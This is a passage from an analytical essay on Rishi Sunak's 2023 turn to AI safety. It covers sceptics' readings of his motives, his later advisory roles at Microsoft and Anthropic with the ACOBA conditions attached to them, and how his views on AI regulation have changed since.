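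Biden's support was valuable but limited. AFP and Bloomberg reported that Sunak hoped for a global AI regulator based in London, but neither leader announced one. On 12 June Sunak was still offering Britain as the "intellectual" and "geographical" home of AI regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). During the November summit, BNN Bloomberg (2023) observed that needing Biden's backing at all showed Britain was the junior partner.

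Sunak now remembers Biden also agreeing to send his vice-president to the summit. Kamala Harris did attend, but Biden did not mention it publicly on 8 June, so he may have promised it later.

### The sceptical reading

Some critics doubted Sunak's sincerity from the start. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at Bristol, wrote in a June 2023 article, republished by the media law blog Inforrm, that the change of heart looked like an opportunistic attempt to reposition Britain. He thought the government wanted to write global standards that suited its own industry. He also noted that it had neglected algorithmic discrimination and was loosening data protection law while claiming to be worried about AI.

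His strongest point, about domestic policy, shows that ministers cared more about some risks than others, but not that they were pretending to care about extreme ones. His other evidence is weaker. He said experts agreed that the risk of extinction was close to zero, a few days after hundreds of them had signed a statement calling for the world to take it seriously. He also treated the taskforce as an attempt to build a "British ChatGPT", which was a fair description in April but going out of date as he wrote.

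ITPro Today reported in October that observers saw the summit as a way to improve the image of a deeply unpopular prime minister who had to hold an election by January 2025. They also saw it as an attempt to regain British influence and attract technology companies while the economy was weak. Dragoș Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, said it made no sense to see a substantial risk "and then you do nothing about it".

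AI was a poor issue for winning votes, and Sunak probably didn't take it up for that reason. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged the summit a brief success that the electorate was unlikely to notice much. If Sunak had thought the subject would save him politically, he would have talked about it constantly. Instead, he told an interviewer in 2026 that he wished he had "spoken to the country more" about AI while he was in office, and he had not made it one of his government's five priorities.

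The evidence is much stronger for the search for a world role, which the government advertised in its own press releases. But ministers had wanted that role for at least five years and had usually talked about ethics and innovation. The search for a role therefore explains why Sunak wanted to lead on AI in June 2023, but not why he chose safety without the warnings about AI risk.

The most personal charge was that Sunak was using AI to prepare for a career after politics. Days before the summit, The New World's *Here's why Rishi Sunak is REALLY talking about the dangers of AI* predicted that he would lose the election, return to California and sit in a large glass office talking about AI. The magazine accused him of building up "Brand Rishi" for that purpose, though it conceded that he did not need the money. The Institute for Government, more gently, suspected that he was thinking partly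 of his legacy and perhaps also of his future, and recalled that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, had gone to work in Silicon Valley.

### The posts at Anthropic and Microsoft

The prediction was roughly right. In October 2025, 15 months after losing the election, Sunak became a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic while remaining an MP, as SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025) reported. Former ministers then had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which judged whether a new job might look like a reward for decisions in office or give the employer an unfair advantage.

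In its advice on the Anthropic post, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), ACOBA found no suggestion that Sunak had taken any decision in expectation of the job, and did not think anybody could reasonably see the role as a reward. It noted that he had met Anthropic once, at a roundtable in May 2023, and might have come across the company at large events. The Cabinet Office said he had made no decisions specific to Anthropic, and that the company's agreements with the government dated from after he left. Sunak told the committee that Anthropic had approached him after he stood down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife.

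This and the timing both count against a bargain between Sunak and Anthropic. In May 2023, nobody could have counted on a job at a two-year-old company that would not approach him until after he had lost an election. But the committee's finding is narrower than it may seem.

- ACOBA relied on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it. It did not investigate his motives, and a private hope of working in California would have left nothing in the files for officials to report.
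- The single roundtable was the meeting of 24 May, which Sunak says led to the summit. His contact with the company was rare but, by his own account, very important.
- The committee considered one employer at a time. The New World had accused him of courting an industry, and the committee itself acknowledged that some of his policies "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic".

The Microsoft post has a more obvious link to his time in office. The company has contracts with British government departments, and in 2023 Sunak unveiled its £2.5 billion investment in data centres and training, according to TechCrunch's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak to advise Microsoft and Anthropic*. But Microsoft's connection with the change of policy in spring is weak. Sunak unveiled the investment late in the year, and Microsoft, although it had put billions into OpenAI, was not one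 of the companies that came to Downing Street on 24 May. One of its British executives did endorse the summit in the announcement of 7 June.

ACOBA advised separately on the Anthropic job in its *Advice Letter* (2025). It had concerns about access and influence in both his Microsoft and Anthropic roles, and Hersey (2025), in *Microsoft, Anthropic roles for former UK leader Sunak raise lobbying concerns*, linked these to the debate over companies lobbying on AI regulation. ACOBA told Sunak that for two years after leaving office he must not lobby the British government for Anthropic or start any contact with it on the company's behalf. It also restricted his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics. These conditions, which protect the government from what he might do for Anthropic now, have no bearing on his motives in 2023.

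Sunak had opposed heavy regulation before he met the heads of the leading AI companies, so his refusal to regulate need not have come from a hope of working for them, as a sceptic might suggest. He also invited China to the summit, although he recalls that leaving it out would have been the "path of least resistance". He says he did so after talking to Biden and his officials, because China was the other country developing the technology. This suggests that pleasing American companies was not his only aim.

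### What he has said since

Sunak's view of regulation has changed less than people sometimes suggest. Days before the summit he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and he passed no AI law. In November 2025 he told a columnist at Bloomberg's New Economy Forum that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were already working well with the British researchers who tested their models. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, took this as a considerable softening since the summit. Sunak had taken, or would soon take, an unpaid seat on the forum's advisory board, according to ACOBA's *Advice* (2026).

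He moved further in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of the harm attackers might do with it. He told Tools and Weapons that governments probably could no longer rely on "an ad hoc approach". He wanted a threshold above which developers would submit their models to an independent expert body, preferably one linked to government, and a settled answer on who would decide on access. He called this a framework and did not say outright that it should be a law, but it would go beyond the voluntary promises he accepted in 2023.

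That summer he sounded more like the investor again. In *Rishi Sunak On AI*, Elliott (2026) quotes him warning that distrust of AI might lead governments to regulate or ban it, and people would then never see its benefits. He had also become more worried about jobs, because AI was spreading faster and into more occupations than earlier technologies had. Elliott describes his free-market views as those of a man "paid to keep the regulators at bay". Sunak had made much the same joke about himself on the podcast, when he said "I would say this, wouldn't I?" about a remark in Anthropic's favour.

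Sunak's recollections of 2023 are most reliable where they match what he said at the time. At the White House on 8 June 2023 he told reporters that technological change was "faster than people had anticipated". He now says the company chiefs had given him that message. He was speaking within about two weeks of their visit, and more than two years before any of them employed him.

His account of who deserves the credit is less reliable, because it makes AI companies look responsible and voluntary testing look wise, which suits the companies he now advises. When he told ACOBA that his background in finance and technology made him a natural fit for Anthropic, he also had a reason to play down his time in office. Microsoft's president began the podcast by asking him about the summit.

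In that interview Sunak did not mention DeepMind's visit in April, the comments he made about guardrails on his way to Japan, or the extinction statement. In June 2023 he had told American reporters that the statement "kind of reminded us that we do need to work urgently".
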